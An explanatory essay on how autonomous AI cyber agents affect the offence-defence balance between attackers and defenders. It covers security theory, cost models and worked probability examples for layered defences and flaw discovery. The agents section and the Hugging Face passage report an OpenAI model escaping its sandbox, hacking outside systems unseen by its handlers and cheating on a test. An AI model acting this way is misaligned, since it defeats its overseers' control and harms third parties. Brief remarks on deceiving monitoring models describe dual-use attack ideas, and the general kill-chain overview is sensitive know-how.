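# Offence, defence and autonomous cyber agents: how the balance works and how to tilt it towards defenders

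## Cyber agents and the idea of an offence-defence balance

An autonomous cyber agent combines an AI model with tools and a control program to carry out multi-step security tasks with little human direction. Such agents search software for flaws, break into networks, write fixes and respond to intruders. These abilities help both attackers and defenders, so researchers and governments want to know which side gains more. They usually describe this as the "offence-defence balance", which compares how much attackers can achieve for a given effort with how much defenders can prevent for theirs. The term comes from the study of war between states and needs some adjustment to apply to software.

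### Flaws, intrusions and the defender's work

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A login page that accepts a blank password has one, and so does a sound database that an administrator has left open to the internet. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability. Finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate jobs, and the second can be slow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites an average of about three weeks for human researchers to build one, a figure from Ablon and Bogart (2017).

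A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. The vendor, the company or group that publishes the software, normally writes the patch, but each machine running the software stays open to attack until someone installs the patch on it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the vendor has a fix, so called because the vendor has had zero days to deal with it. A machine's exposure window is the time between when attackers can first use a vulnerability and when that machine is protected against it. Two clinics running the same program can therefore have very different windows, such as two days and eight months.

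Practitioners call the stages of an intrusion the kill chain. It begins with reconnaissance, when the attacker learns which machines, programs and people the target has. Then comes initial access, through an exploit, a stolen password or an email that tricks an employee. Next, the attacker tries to gain an administrator's rights and to move from machine to machine ("lateral movement") until they can reach something valuable. The last stage is impact, when the attacker does the damage, such as copying records, encrypting files for ransom or stopping a pump. The attacker usually also needs a channel for sending orders to the software planted inside, and Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that too much traffic on it can alert the defender. None of these steps has to be novel, and Lohn also notes that simple attacks have often worked.

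Defenders harden their systems, detect intruders, respond to them and recover afterwards. Hardening includes writing and testing code carefully, installing patches, limiting who can reach what, and requiring a second proof of identity besides the password. Lohn places most of cyber defence at this stage, long before any attack. Detection means watching records of activity for signs of an intruder, which in a large organisation produces a great many alerts every day, most of them false. To respond, staff disconnect infected machines, cancel stolen passwords and shut the intruder out. Recovery means restoring data from backups and getting services running again.

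### What makes a system an agent

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, the program around the model that splits up the work, runs tools and checks results. The harness sends the model a goal and what is known so far. The model proposes a next step, and the harness carries it out with a tool and returns the result. This loop repeats, sometimes thousands of times, until the goal is reached or the budget runs out. The tools are ordinary security software, such as a code search, a debugger or a scanner that lists which machines on a network respond.

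The last part is permissions, which are the accounts and machines the agent can technically use and the actions it can take. Permissions can be wider than the agent's scope, which is what someone has authorised it to access and do. An agent that has an administrator's password but was told to examine a single server has permissions well beyond its scope.

An agent is more autonomous the more steps it takes between human decisions. In September 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) described AI as mainly automating single tasks and only beginning to be able to carry out complex operations from reconnaissance to impact. That description was soon out of date. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026) opens with an OpenAI model that had escaped a supposedly secure sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and hacked outside systems without its handlers' knowledge.

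In a hypothetical example of how the parts fit together, a water company runs a website where customers enter their meter readings, and someone asks an agent to check whether one customer can see another's records.

Suppose first that the company's own security officer does this. The agent gets the site's source code and a test copy filled with made-up customers. The model reads the code and reports a place where the site doesn't seem to check who is asking. This is a candidate finding, a possible flaw that nobody has confirmed yet. The harness tries it on the test copy, which returns the wrong customer's record. The agent drafts a patch, runs the site's tests to check that billing still works, and passes the patch to an engineer, who has to approve and install it.

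Now suppose that a thief gives an agent the same task. This agent probably has no source code and sees the site only from outside. It also has no test copy, so it can confirm the flaw only by breaking into the real site, and each failed attempt may trigger an alert. Once an attempt returns a record, the agent only has to copy the records. It doesn't have to write a patch or keep the billing system running.

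The model needs much the same knowledge in both runs. The two sides differ in what they can see, what they have permission to do, and how much work remains once the flaw is confirmed. A model's developer may try to tell them apart with safeguards, meaning trained refusals, classifiers (programs that sort requests by apparent risk) and account monitoring, but the opening request can read the same in both cases. The developer has no control over a thief who uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, made the same observation about people before such agents existed. She wrote in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that one of the best ways to protect a system is penetration testing, a controlled attack on oneself.

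### The balance between states

The political scientist Robert Jervis established the offence-defence balance in the theory of conflict. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he asked why states that want only to keep what they have still end up in arms races and wars. A large part of his answer is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the householder without threatening the neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open also threatened any country with a coast, trade or colonies.

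Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He split the question of which has the advantage into two parts. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defensive spending to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces a state already has, it is better to strike or to wait.

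The question about dollars matters mostly for arms races. If each side can restore its security by adding half of what its rival has just added, a first dollar leads to fifty cents, then twenty-five, and total spending levels off at about two dollars. If each side has to add more than its rival did, spending grows without limit. The question about striking first matters in crises. Where the first blow is likely to decide a war, even a state that wants peace has a reason to attack. European leaders in 1914 thought they were in that position, and their belief helped cause the war before trenches and machine guns proved them wrong.

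Combining the two variables gives four worlds. The worst, which Jervis calls "doubly dangerous", is where offence has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive and defensive postures apart. Where defence has the advantage but the postures look alike, states that want to keep the status quo can often tolerate one another's forces. Where offence has the advantage but attackers have to build recognisably different weapons, aggression is possible, but other states get some warning. The safest world is where defence has the advantage and everyone can tell the postures apart.

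Cyber operations seem to be a case where nobody can reliably tell offence from defence. Slayton argues that an adversary can easily mistake defensive intelligence-gathering for preparation to attack, because the two differ in intent, not technique. If so, which side has the advantage determines whether the result is the doubly dangerous world or a tolerable one.

Jervis's definition is hard to measure. In 1998 two other scholars of international relations, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, defined the balance as a ratio of costs:

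balance = cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory ÷ cost of the defender's forces

A higher number favours the defender. By an old rule of thumb, an invader needs three soldiers for every defender, so if soldiers cost the same on both sides, the balance on land is about three.

Both halves of the ratio are hard to apply to contests over software. A thief who copies a database has taken no territory, and the owner still has the original. Lohn notes that estimates of what offensive cyber operations cost vary by a factor of a million. Figures for defence are easier to find, and Murphy and Stone quote a projection of $213 billion for 2025. But high spending on defence could mean either that attackers have the advantage or that defenders have a lot to protect.

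### Value, skill and particular operations

Many policymakers and analysts have assumed that cyberspace favours the offence. When Slayton looked at what they meant, she found different ideas under one name, which she lists in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017). Some compared the costs of attack and defence, some the payoff per unit of effort, and some had in mind the advantage of moving first. Her own definition brings in what each side stands to gain:

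(benefit of offence − cost of offence), relative to (benefit of defence − cost of defence)

On this definition an expensive attack can still be worth making, and a cheap one can be pointless.

Slayton grants that the usual case for offence has some merit. If flaws are scattered at random through a system, and the attacker searches for them to exploit while the defender searches for them to patch, then a larger and more complex system has more flaws, and the defender is less likely to find every one first. But organisations can improve their odds by checking for common errors before release, scanning continually and keeping software up to date. They also have complete access to their own systems, which the attacker lacks. She concludes that the failures of defence up to 2017 were largely failures of management, and that attackers succeeded because their goals were relatively simple. On this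 view, cyberspace as a whole has no single offence-defence balance, because the balance is between two particular adversaries and depends on each one's goals and skill at managing complicated technology.

Slayton's test case was Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plants and became public in 2010. She estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran tens of millions. Most of the attackers' money went on intelligence. Sabotaging a centrifuge takes detailed knowledge of how the plant runs, and engineers carry much of that in their heads, so human spies had to collect it. Despite the expense, the worm set Iran's programme back by less than three months.

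On cost alone, defence came out ahead by roughly ten to one. Slayton's second estimate, that both sides appeared to value the programme at around $10 billion a year, suggests why the attack went ahead anyway. A delay of nearly three months would then be worth a little under $2.5 billion, several times what the attackers paid. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and the value of the delay is only rough arithmetic on them, but they show how a cost ratio can favour the defender without giving the attacker a reason to hold back.

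The political scientist Brandon Valeriano objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replied that people study Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis because they were influential, whether or not they were typical. That is a fair reason to study Stuxnet, but as her own theory predicts, the cost figures are not a guide to ordinary ransomware, which doesn't require centrifuge engineers.

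They also disagreed about measurement. Valeriano thought that war games could show how likely an attack was to succeed. Slayton had asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise about this and learned that the organisers did not count intrusion attempts. Counting would have distracted the people making them, and the exercise was too artificial to be a good source of data anyway. With agents, a harness can log every attempt with almost no effort and without distracting anyone, but the artificial setting is still a problem.

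Slayton's accounts of cost also suggest why agents matter so much. Skilled labour was the largest expense on both sides of Stuxnet: people who find and exploit zero-days, administrators who defend systems, and engineers who understand the plant. An agent that can do part of that work changes the largest item in both budgets, and nothing in her framework implies that it changes them equally.

### What "favours offence" can refer to

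Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology did not try to settle these disagreements when he considered AI. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defence and nine that it favours offence, and added forty-eight claims about the character of cyber conflict from work by Jason Healey, Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. He then asked how AI might alter each one, and identified forty-four expected effects, which point in different directions. Lohn calls these assessments preliminary, and each would need its own study.

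One reason he finds no single balance is that people have different outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | Offence gains when | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | More actors find it worthwhile to attack | Attacks can multiply while each one does less harm |
| Cost | Attackers pay less, or defenders pay more, for the same result | Estimates of attackers' costs are very uncertain |
| Damage | Attacks steal, disrupt or destroy more | Many effects have been small and reversible, but years of quiet spying add up |
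| Coercion | The threat of attack wins concessions | Influence can grow while actual attacks become rarer |
| Inconvenience | Defenders accept more friction to stay equally safe | Nobody records the friction as an attack |

These measures can easily diverge. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts in a year and 2 per cent succeed. The next year, agents let them make 4,000 attempts, but better defences cut the success rate to 0.5 per cent. Attacks have quadrupled, the number of successful break-ins is still twenty, and defenders have spent more on security.

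Lohn concludes that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that even a good one would be of limited use. The aim is to shift the balance towards defenders, whoever is ahead today. He therefore asks whether and how AI will change the balance, which people can study without agreeing on where it stands now. They still have to specify an outcome and a particular attacker and defender. For example, a cheaper way of finding flaws might reduce a software company's losses while increasing those of the customers slowest to install fixes.

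### Who attacks and who defends

States have the largest teams, the most secret tools and networks built to hide where an attack comes from. They spy, sabotage and sometimes steal on behalf of their own companies. Criminals mostly want money, and they often use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some criminal groups are large and skilled, and some employ state hackers working on the side. Many operate from countries that shield them from prosecution. Novices have little skill and depend on tools that other people wrote. Most of Lohn's "thrill seekers" are novices, and political activists and terrorists have also tended to have little technical ability. Insiders already have access, so they can do great damage with little skill.

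A state already employs experts, so it would gain mainly speed and volume from an agent, while a novice would gain expertise they didn't have.

On the defending side, the organisation under attack often relies on others to protect it. A clinic may buy its antivirus software from one firm and its patient records system from another, and it depends on both to fix their products. Large vendors matter most, since one patch from them can protect millions of machines, and they can pay for staff who watch for intruders day and night. Infrastructure operators run water, power and transport systems, which are numerous, varied and hard to defend well, and whose failure can cause physical harm. Small organisations cannot afford a security team, yet they make up much of the critical infrastructure and can give an attacker an easy way into a larger target. Volunteer maintainers look after open-source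 software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse. Large companies build this code into their products, even though the person responsible for it may only work on it in their spare time.

Murphy and Stone divide this population into two groups. "Leading-edge" organisations take cyber risk seriously and can change their defences quickly. "Trailing-edge" organisations run old software, staff security poorly and install patches late. British government figures they cite suggest that many businesses are in the second group. 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

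This neglect may have been a reasonable risk. Attacks need skilled people, who are far fewer than vulnerable companies, and most companies are not worth their time. Suppose a break-in takes $5,000 of skilled labour and a small shop would yield $1,000. The shop is safe, however bad its defences. If an agent cuts the cost to $200, the shop becomes a target even though nothing about it has changed. Murphy and Stone expect attacks on such organisations to rise sharply, and defences to improve only after substantial damage.

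Maschmeyer (2026) argues in *Deception and Detection* that defence has more to gain from AI automation than offence, which seems to contradict Murphy and Stone. He says attackers need creative deception, which AI models struggle with, while defenders detect intruders by recognising patterns, which models are very good at. But they could both be right, because Maschmeyer is writing about states that invest in automated defence, and Murphy and Stone about firms that invest in hardly any. Maschmeyer's argument is easier to overturn, since it depends on models staying poor at deception, and a new model could change that within months.

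## Which advantages of each side agents change

Maschmeyer's case for defence rests on one difference between the two jobs: attackers have to deceive, and defenders have to detect. The eighteen arguments that Lohn collected name many more, though he did not judge whether they were right. Sorted by subject, they are:

| Subject | Helps the defender | Helps the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Defenders design the network; they can limit damage in advance; they can install as much computing power as they can afford | |
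| Observation | Defenders can watch their own network | Targets are easy to find |
| Number of tries | An intruder must get through every defence | One success is enough |
| Time | An attack takes time | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Choice | Attacks are mostly illegal; they may provoke retaliation | Attackers choose the victim; they choose the goal |
| Reliability and approval | | Defenders' systems have to keep working; defenders have more bureaucracy |
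| Shared weaknesses | Defenders outnumber attackers and can pool what they learn | Many products repeat the same mistake; many organisations depend on the same component |

Agents affect most of these advantages, often for both sides. For example, they ease attackers' shortage of skilled people and defenders' shortage of people to read security logs.

### Terrain and observation

Whoever runs a computer network decides which machines connect to each other, what each account may do and which software to trust. They can also prepare in advance to limit the damage from an attack. An organisation with secure backups can recover from an attack that wipes its machines, and election officials can still count paper ballots if they lose the counting machines.

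Most organisations have never made full use of this advantage because doing so takes so much skilled labour. One American government catalogue of security measures runs to almost 500 pages. Much of the work it prescribes is easy but there is a lot of it, which suits an agent. Lohn expects individuals, small organisations and infrastructure operators to benefit most, since large companies already employ experts. With expert-level agents, a small organisation might even become a harder target than a large one, because it has less to attack.

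Defenders can also use more computing power inside their own network than intruders can. They can run a large model on their own servers to scan a gigabyte of software for flaws. An intruder would risk detection by running such a model on a victim's machine or by sending the gigabyte out to a remote model. Intruders may therefore have to use weaker models than defenders do. But this applies only where the defender controls the machines. Anyone can download open-source software and search it for flaws with the best model they can afford, without the defender noticing.

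Control of the terrain can also backfire. If an agent has the authority to disconnect machines and cancel accounts, an attacker who fools it can lock out the organisation's own staff. Withers (2025), in the CNAS report *Tipping the Scales*, compares this to an autoimmune disease. Organisations also lose resilience if they let agents replace manual controls. Lohn's example is a self-driving car without a steering wheel, which nobody can drive once an attacker has taken over its software.

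Defenders can record almost anything that happens on their network, but they have rarely had enough people to read the records and often discard data to keep the volume manageable. Attackers have taken advantage of this. Rob Joyce, when he led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, said that his people put in the time to know a network better than its designers and defenders did. Agents can read far more of the data, at any hour, and follow up alerts that a person would never reach.

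Maschmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and that the OpenAI model attacked after escaping its sandbox. Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost at once with the help of its own AI agents. The intruder was easy to notice because it tried to find and exploit flaws on a large scale, taking 17,600 actions in four days, but it still got in. When staff tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they had to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

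Attackers could regain ground by deceiving the models that watch for them. Lohn notes that there have historically been more ways to deceive more capable models. Attackers' agents could also become harder to detect. Withers reports that the traffic carrying human operators' orders was central to uncovering the extent of Russia's compromise of SolarWinds, an American software supplier. An agent that could make its own decisions would need little or no such traffic, but it would have to run on the victim's hardware, so how much this helps attackers depends on how capable small models become.

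### One success, or every layer?

People in security often say that defenders have to stop every attack, while attackers need only one success. Others reply that an intruder has to get past every layer of defence unseen, while the defender only has to catch them once. Both can be true, because the first is about repeated campaigns and the second is about the steps within one campaign.

Suppose a network has *L* layers of defence, and layer *i* catches an intruder with probability *dᵢ*. If the layers work independently and a single alarm is enough, *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) gives the chance that an intruder gets past all of them as:

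P(missed) = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − d_L)

If five layers each independently catch 30 per cent of intruders, about 17 per cent (0.7⁵) get past all five, so together the layers catch about 83 per cent.

But attackers can try again. If they run ten independent campaigns against this network, the chance that at least one gets through undetected is 1 − 0.832¹⁰, or about 84 per cent. To keep the expected number of undetected intrusions constant against ten times as many attempts, the defender must either add six or seven layers of the same quality or raise the share that each of the five existing layers catches from 30 to 56 per cent. A hundred times as many attempts would require about thirteen more layers. *Defense in Depth* (2019) uses a mathematical model to reach the same general conclusion, that the number of defences needed grows more slowly than the number of attackers. *Defending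 Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that fairly small improvements in layers may offset exponential growth in independent attackers.

These results depend heavily on both the layers and the attempts being independent. If all five layers look for the same signs, an intruder who gets past one gets past them all, and 70 per cent get through instead of 17. CSET, Lohn's research centre at Georgetown, points out that mass attacks by worms or networks of hijacked machines typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, so a thousand copies of one worm are little better than a single try. If agents each adapt to what they find, a thousand of them could be much closer to a thousand independent tries, and this may be the most important advantage they give attackers.

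Lohn sounds less confident in an op-ed, *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), which warns that adaptive attackers operating at large scale could break down layered defence. This is compatible with the more hopeful models, which show that extra layers would work but don't show whether defenders will install them.

Extra layers also produce more false alarms, which add up in the same way. If each of five independent layers wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events, together they flag about 4.9 per cent. On a network with 100,000 harmless events a day, that is about 4,900 false alarms, compared with 1,000 from a single layer. Few organisations have the staff to check so many. If agents can investigate alerts reliably, defenders can use more layers and make each one more sensitive.

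Neither slogan covers every attack. The Heartbleed flaw let attackers read other people's private data from websites that anyone could reach, so they had few layers of defence to pass. By contrast, a spy who wants to stay in a network for years may have to break back in every time the defenders remove them. A failed attempt can also reveal an attacker's tools and the servers they work from.

Lohn also applies the first slogan to the search for flaws. He imagines a strong defensive agent that finds and deals with a million flaws and attack techniques, and a weaker attacking agent that finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million, the attacker has a way in. If the attacker's thousand are a random draw from all there are to find, of which the defender has dealt with 99.9 per cent, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of holding at least one that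 works. At 99.99 per cent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

But if the stronger agent finds everything that the weaker one can, the weaker attacker gains nothing. Withers also asks whether it does and leaves the question open, noting that weaker human researchers sometimes find flaws that stronger ones miss.

### Time

Cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected a decisive cyber offensive. Withers argues that human time was an important limit. Sophisticated operations take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. To have an attack ready when a war begins, a state has to choose targets, break in and keep its access long before it knows what it will need, and much of that work is wasted. A state supporting an invasion is therefore less free to choose when to attack than a criminal, who can wait for someone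 to announce a new flaw.

Agents could shorten the preparation for a cyberattack from months to days. That would make cyberattacks more useful in war and give defenders less warning. Withers worries that it could also make military first strikes more attractive and let a conflict escalate faster than diplomats can respond.

Lohn cautions that a campaign remains slow if any essential part of it does. Suppose an operation takes 100 days, with 60 spent on research and writing exploits and 40 on waiting for human decisions. Agents that do the first part ten times faster cut the total to 46 days, which is only a little over twice as fast. Attackers also often move slowly on purpose to avoid detection. But if they don't need to hit a particular target, they can make up for lack of speed by attacking many at once. An attacker who wants to cause havoc in a city can try the dam, the power grid, the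 police station and the fire department together, and needs only one of those attacks to succeed in time.

Defenders also benefit from speed, since their agents can respond before a human team has finished reading the first alert. They can also slow attackers down. Networks already lock accounts after several wrong passwords, and they could require human approval before anyone deletes or encrypts important files. A ten-minute wait could ruin an attack designed to finish in five minutes, though it matters little to an intruder who has spent three months preparing. *Defense in Depth* concludes that defenders may not have to act as quickly as attackers. Defenders lose this advantage if the organisation removes the delays because they annoy users too much.

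### The choice of victim and goal

Older automated attacks were not very selective. A ransomware worm encrypts whatever it reaches, subject to at most a few simple rules. For example, some Russian criminal groups spare machines with a Russian keyboard layout installed. An agent could inspect a victim's systems first, then decide whether the victim is worth attacking and what to do there.

An agent could also supply knowledge of unusual equipment, such as industrial control systems. Lohn thinks this helps attackers more, because defenders usually know their own systems already. In Slayton's account of Stuxnet, intelligence about the target was the attackers' largest expense. An agent might reduce that expense, but not the cost of learning what the plant's engineers knew and never wrote down.

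Withers argues that the cost of running the most capable AI models favours attackers, because they can choose their targets. Traditional security software costs little to run, so a defender can use it on everything. The most capable AI models cost more to run, and they do better the longer they run. If examining one program thoroughly costs $100, a company with 10,000 programs would have to pay $1 million to check them all, while an attacker could pick fifty and pay $5,000.

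This puts the defender at a lasting disadvantage only if expensive new models keep finding flaws that cheaper ones miss. Withers expects that they will, because complex software contains an effectively unlimited number of flaws. But he also reports that the price of a given level of AI capability has been falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the company could pay $100,000 for a search that would have cost $1 million a year earlier. Defenders can also share the cost, since a single search of a popular open-source library can benefit everyone who uses it.

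Agents have less effect on the law or the fear of retaliation, neither of which stopped worldwide attacks such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Investigators trying to identify an attacker might lose clues such as working hours or language, but they would still have the attacker's servers, motives and intercepted messages. Lohn adds that AI may be poor at judging what a victim will tolerate, which could make states reluctant to use agents, or cause states that do use them to escalate a conflict by accident.

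### Reliability and approval

Defenders always run a risk when they change their systems, because a bad repair can do as much harm as the attack it was meant to prevent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many other industries. If an agent gets 95 per cent of its actions right, an attacker who makes 100 attempts can usually tolerate the five failures, but a hospital that lets the agent change the settings on 100 machines may find that five have stopped working.

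Attackers have an advantage while agents are unreliable. If agents become reliable, defenders have more to gain, because they have a huge backlog of simple work that has to be done correctly.

Some attackers need reliability too. Maschmeyer points out that an agent sent to steal particular data might attack the wrong company or make up plausible data, and its handlers might not notice. Such errors would matter little to a criminal looking for any victim who can pay, but a great deal to an intelligence service.

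Defenders also need permission more often than attackers do. A security team may need approval to buy a tool, wipe a laptop or take a service offline. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospital systems take an average of 471 days to deploy a fix. If agents speed up the technical work but approvals take as long as before, attackers gain because they need fewer approvals. Organisations can reverse this by deciding in advance what an agent may do without asking. But giving an agent more authority also lets an attacker who fools it do more.

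### Shared weaknesses

Lohn distinguishes two kinds of shared weakness. A *systematic* vulnerability is one that many developers reproduce separately, for instance by copying a bad example from an instruction website. A *systemic* one comes from dependence on the same component or supplier, such as the widely used Log4j library. AI could make both worse. If a few models write much of the world's software, the same flaws will recur throughout it. Models could also make software larger and more interconnected, so that more organisations depend on parts they don't know about. But developers can tell a model to vary its designs, which is hard to arrange among thousands of human programmers, and agents can trace dependencies too complex for people to follow.

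Defenders can share what they learn. When one organisation identifies a new attack, others can often block it automatically. Attackers have more to lose by sharing, because defenders read their forums and study their tools. Agents could make defenders' sharing faster and more useful, if defenders can block or fix the problem once they know about it. They may not be able to do either for hardware flaws, in which case publicity helps attackers more than defenders.

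### Attackers first, defenders later?

Guo, Potter and colleagues argue that AI will probably benefit attackers more in the short term. They base this on the general asymmetry between the sides, on economics and on what they call equivalence classes, which are defensive abilities that attackers can also use. For example, a model that can write patches and tests can also write exploits. They surveyed how people were using AI in early 2025 and found that it was already helping with testing and attack detection. They found no demonstrated effect on deploying finished fixes, which is one of the few tasks in their survey that mainly helps defenders. They think the balance could eventually tip towards defence if there is a coordinated effort to build safer systems and give defenders early access.

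Withers gives a similar warning, based on running costs, faster attacks and unreliable agents. But he believes that AI has helped defenders on balance so far. He says he gives more space to the possibility that it could favour attackers because that would be so destabilising, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger.

Maschmeyer also expects attackers to do well while organisations are slow to adopt AI. After that, he expects defenders to have a lasting advantage, especially large organisations and security companies with a lot of data to train their models on.

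Withers and Maschmeyer disagree most about sophisticated operations by states, rather than about timing. Withers thinks a shortage of human time limits these operations, so automation could transform them. Maschmeyer thinks their success depends on creativity and deception, so automation will change them least. The Hugging Face breach supports Maschmeyer only weakly. The model was trying to cheat on a test, so its noisy methods are little evidence of how well an agent could hide if a state built it to.

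They also make different assumptions about the supply of flaws. If it is effectively endless, as Withers believes, better models will always find more, and attackers can concentrate their spending wherever they like. Maschmeyer accepts that determined attackers will still find flaws, but expects vulnerable targets to become scarcer as defenders adopt AI. Lohn leaves open the possibility that defenders will find and fix most flaws, so that even a superhuman attacker has little left to exploit.

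Some evidence on this comes from Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find flaws in software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of vulnerabilities exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

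However, the number exploited did not change. The share fell only because the firms disclosed more flaws, and the extra disclosures did not lead to extra attacks. This is good news for defenders who get a powerful model early, but it doesn't show what happens when attackers have the same model.

### What designers can change

Lohn's companion brief, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), recommends ways to improve the defenders' position, several of which concern terrain and time. Designers can add delays and human approvals to dangerous actions, keep manual controls, and train people to use them. They can run AI on the device itself and remove internet connections the device then no longer needs. They can also avoid giving one AI system access to all of an organisation's secrets or controls, because that system would be an extremely valuable target.

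Other recommendations would make defenders' obligations easier to meet. Lohn wants developers to earn more credit for models that do simple jobs without errors, and less for displays of originality, which he thinks attackers need more than defenders do. He wants funders to support ways to patch software while it runs, so that administrators don't have to choose between security and keeping a service available. Funders could also pay for software with mathematical proofs of security, which would eliminate some flaws. Organisations can rehearse emergencies so that they already know who may shut down a critical system.

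Designers can reduce how much an attacker gains from being free to choose a victim, a moment and a goal, though they can do little about the freedom itself. Public services have to be easy to find, defenders will always need their systems to work, and the law and the risk of retaliation are matters for governments. A hospital, for example, can require a second person's approval to delete its backups, even though it can't stop a criminal from attacking on a holiday weekend.

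## What happens when both sides grow stronger

Better agents will strengthen both attackers and defenders, but equal gains don't necessarily cancel out. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled invasions and searches for software flaws. They found that equal growth helps the attacker while both sides are weak and the defender once both are strong.

A fixed ratio of attack to defence spending cannot show how the balance changes as both sides invest more. If $3 million of attack always overcomes $1 million of defence, then $6 million must overcome $2 million, and scale makes no difference. Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio takes the defender's forces as given, so it could differ for a larger defender, though they did not stress this point. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead write the attacker's expected success as a function of both sides' investments, *F(A,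 D)*, a version of what economists call a contest success function. They can then raise *A* and *D* together and see how the attacker's expected success changes.

### Gaps in a wall

Garfinkel and Dafoe start with a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, since an invader can go round it. Doubling the spending closes the gap, so the second half of the money buys far more security than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's 1940 invasion plan relied on that gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done better if both countries had invested twice as much.

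Their model of a ground invasion illustrates this idea with numbers. Suppose an attack could come at any of ten points, only one unit of troops can usefully fit at each, and defenders can stop attackers of up to twice their own strength. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can. With one unit on each side, 0.8 units of attackers get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, the number falls back to 0.8, and with five nobody gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop a full unit of attackers.

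The Normandy landings of 1944 fit the pattern. The Allies used disinformation to make the German army guard many possible landing sites, then concentrated their forces on five beaches, where they still suffered several times the Germans' casualties. With much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended every plausible site more easily, while the Allies would have had to land more troops when one beach was already congested. The Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything if both forces had been much smaller.

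### Flaws as gaps

In software, the gaps are flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Garfinkel and Dafoe call each of these a zero-day, and give the expected number as:

zero-days = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of flaws in the software, and *A* and *D* are the numbers that the attacker and defender would find. The first factor is what the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when both find all ten. The number rises at first because two random searches that each find only a few flaws rarely find the same ones, then falls because they overlap more as each finds more.

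An attacker also has to do more work as the defender finds more of the flaws. If there are ten flaws in total, the attacker has to find two to expect one zero-day when the defender has found five, but all ten when the defender has found nine.

Equal growth on both sides eventually favours defenders if they can cover every point of attack and covering a point is enough to hold it. Not every contest meets these conditions. Suppose a ship faces 100 missiles, fires one interceptor at each, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. About 20 missiles get through. With 1,000 missiles and 1,000 interceptors, about 200 get through. Enough interceptors to fill the sky would change this, but they would probably get in one another's way.

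Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that tools for finding flaws automatically would act like extra investment on both sides, helping attackers first and defenders later. They assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that no new flaws appear during the contest, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left to find. They report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions, such as diminishing returns.

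### Finding a flaw and closing it

Their formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, before anyone has written or installed a patch. A simple illustration adds the repair. Suppose that attackers find a share *a* of the *N* flaws, that defenders independently find a share *d*, and that defenders close each flaw they find in time with probability *p*. Then:

usable flaws = *N* × *a* × (1 − *d* × *p*)

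When *p* is 1, this is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula in different notation. The table shows the rounded number of usable flaws out of 100 when both sides search equally well.

| Share each side finds | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| 80% | 16 | 22 | 42 | 61 |
| 95% | 5 | 14 | 41 | 68 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

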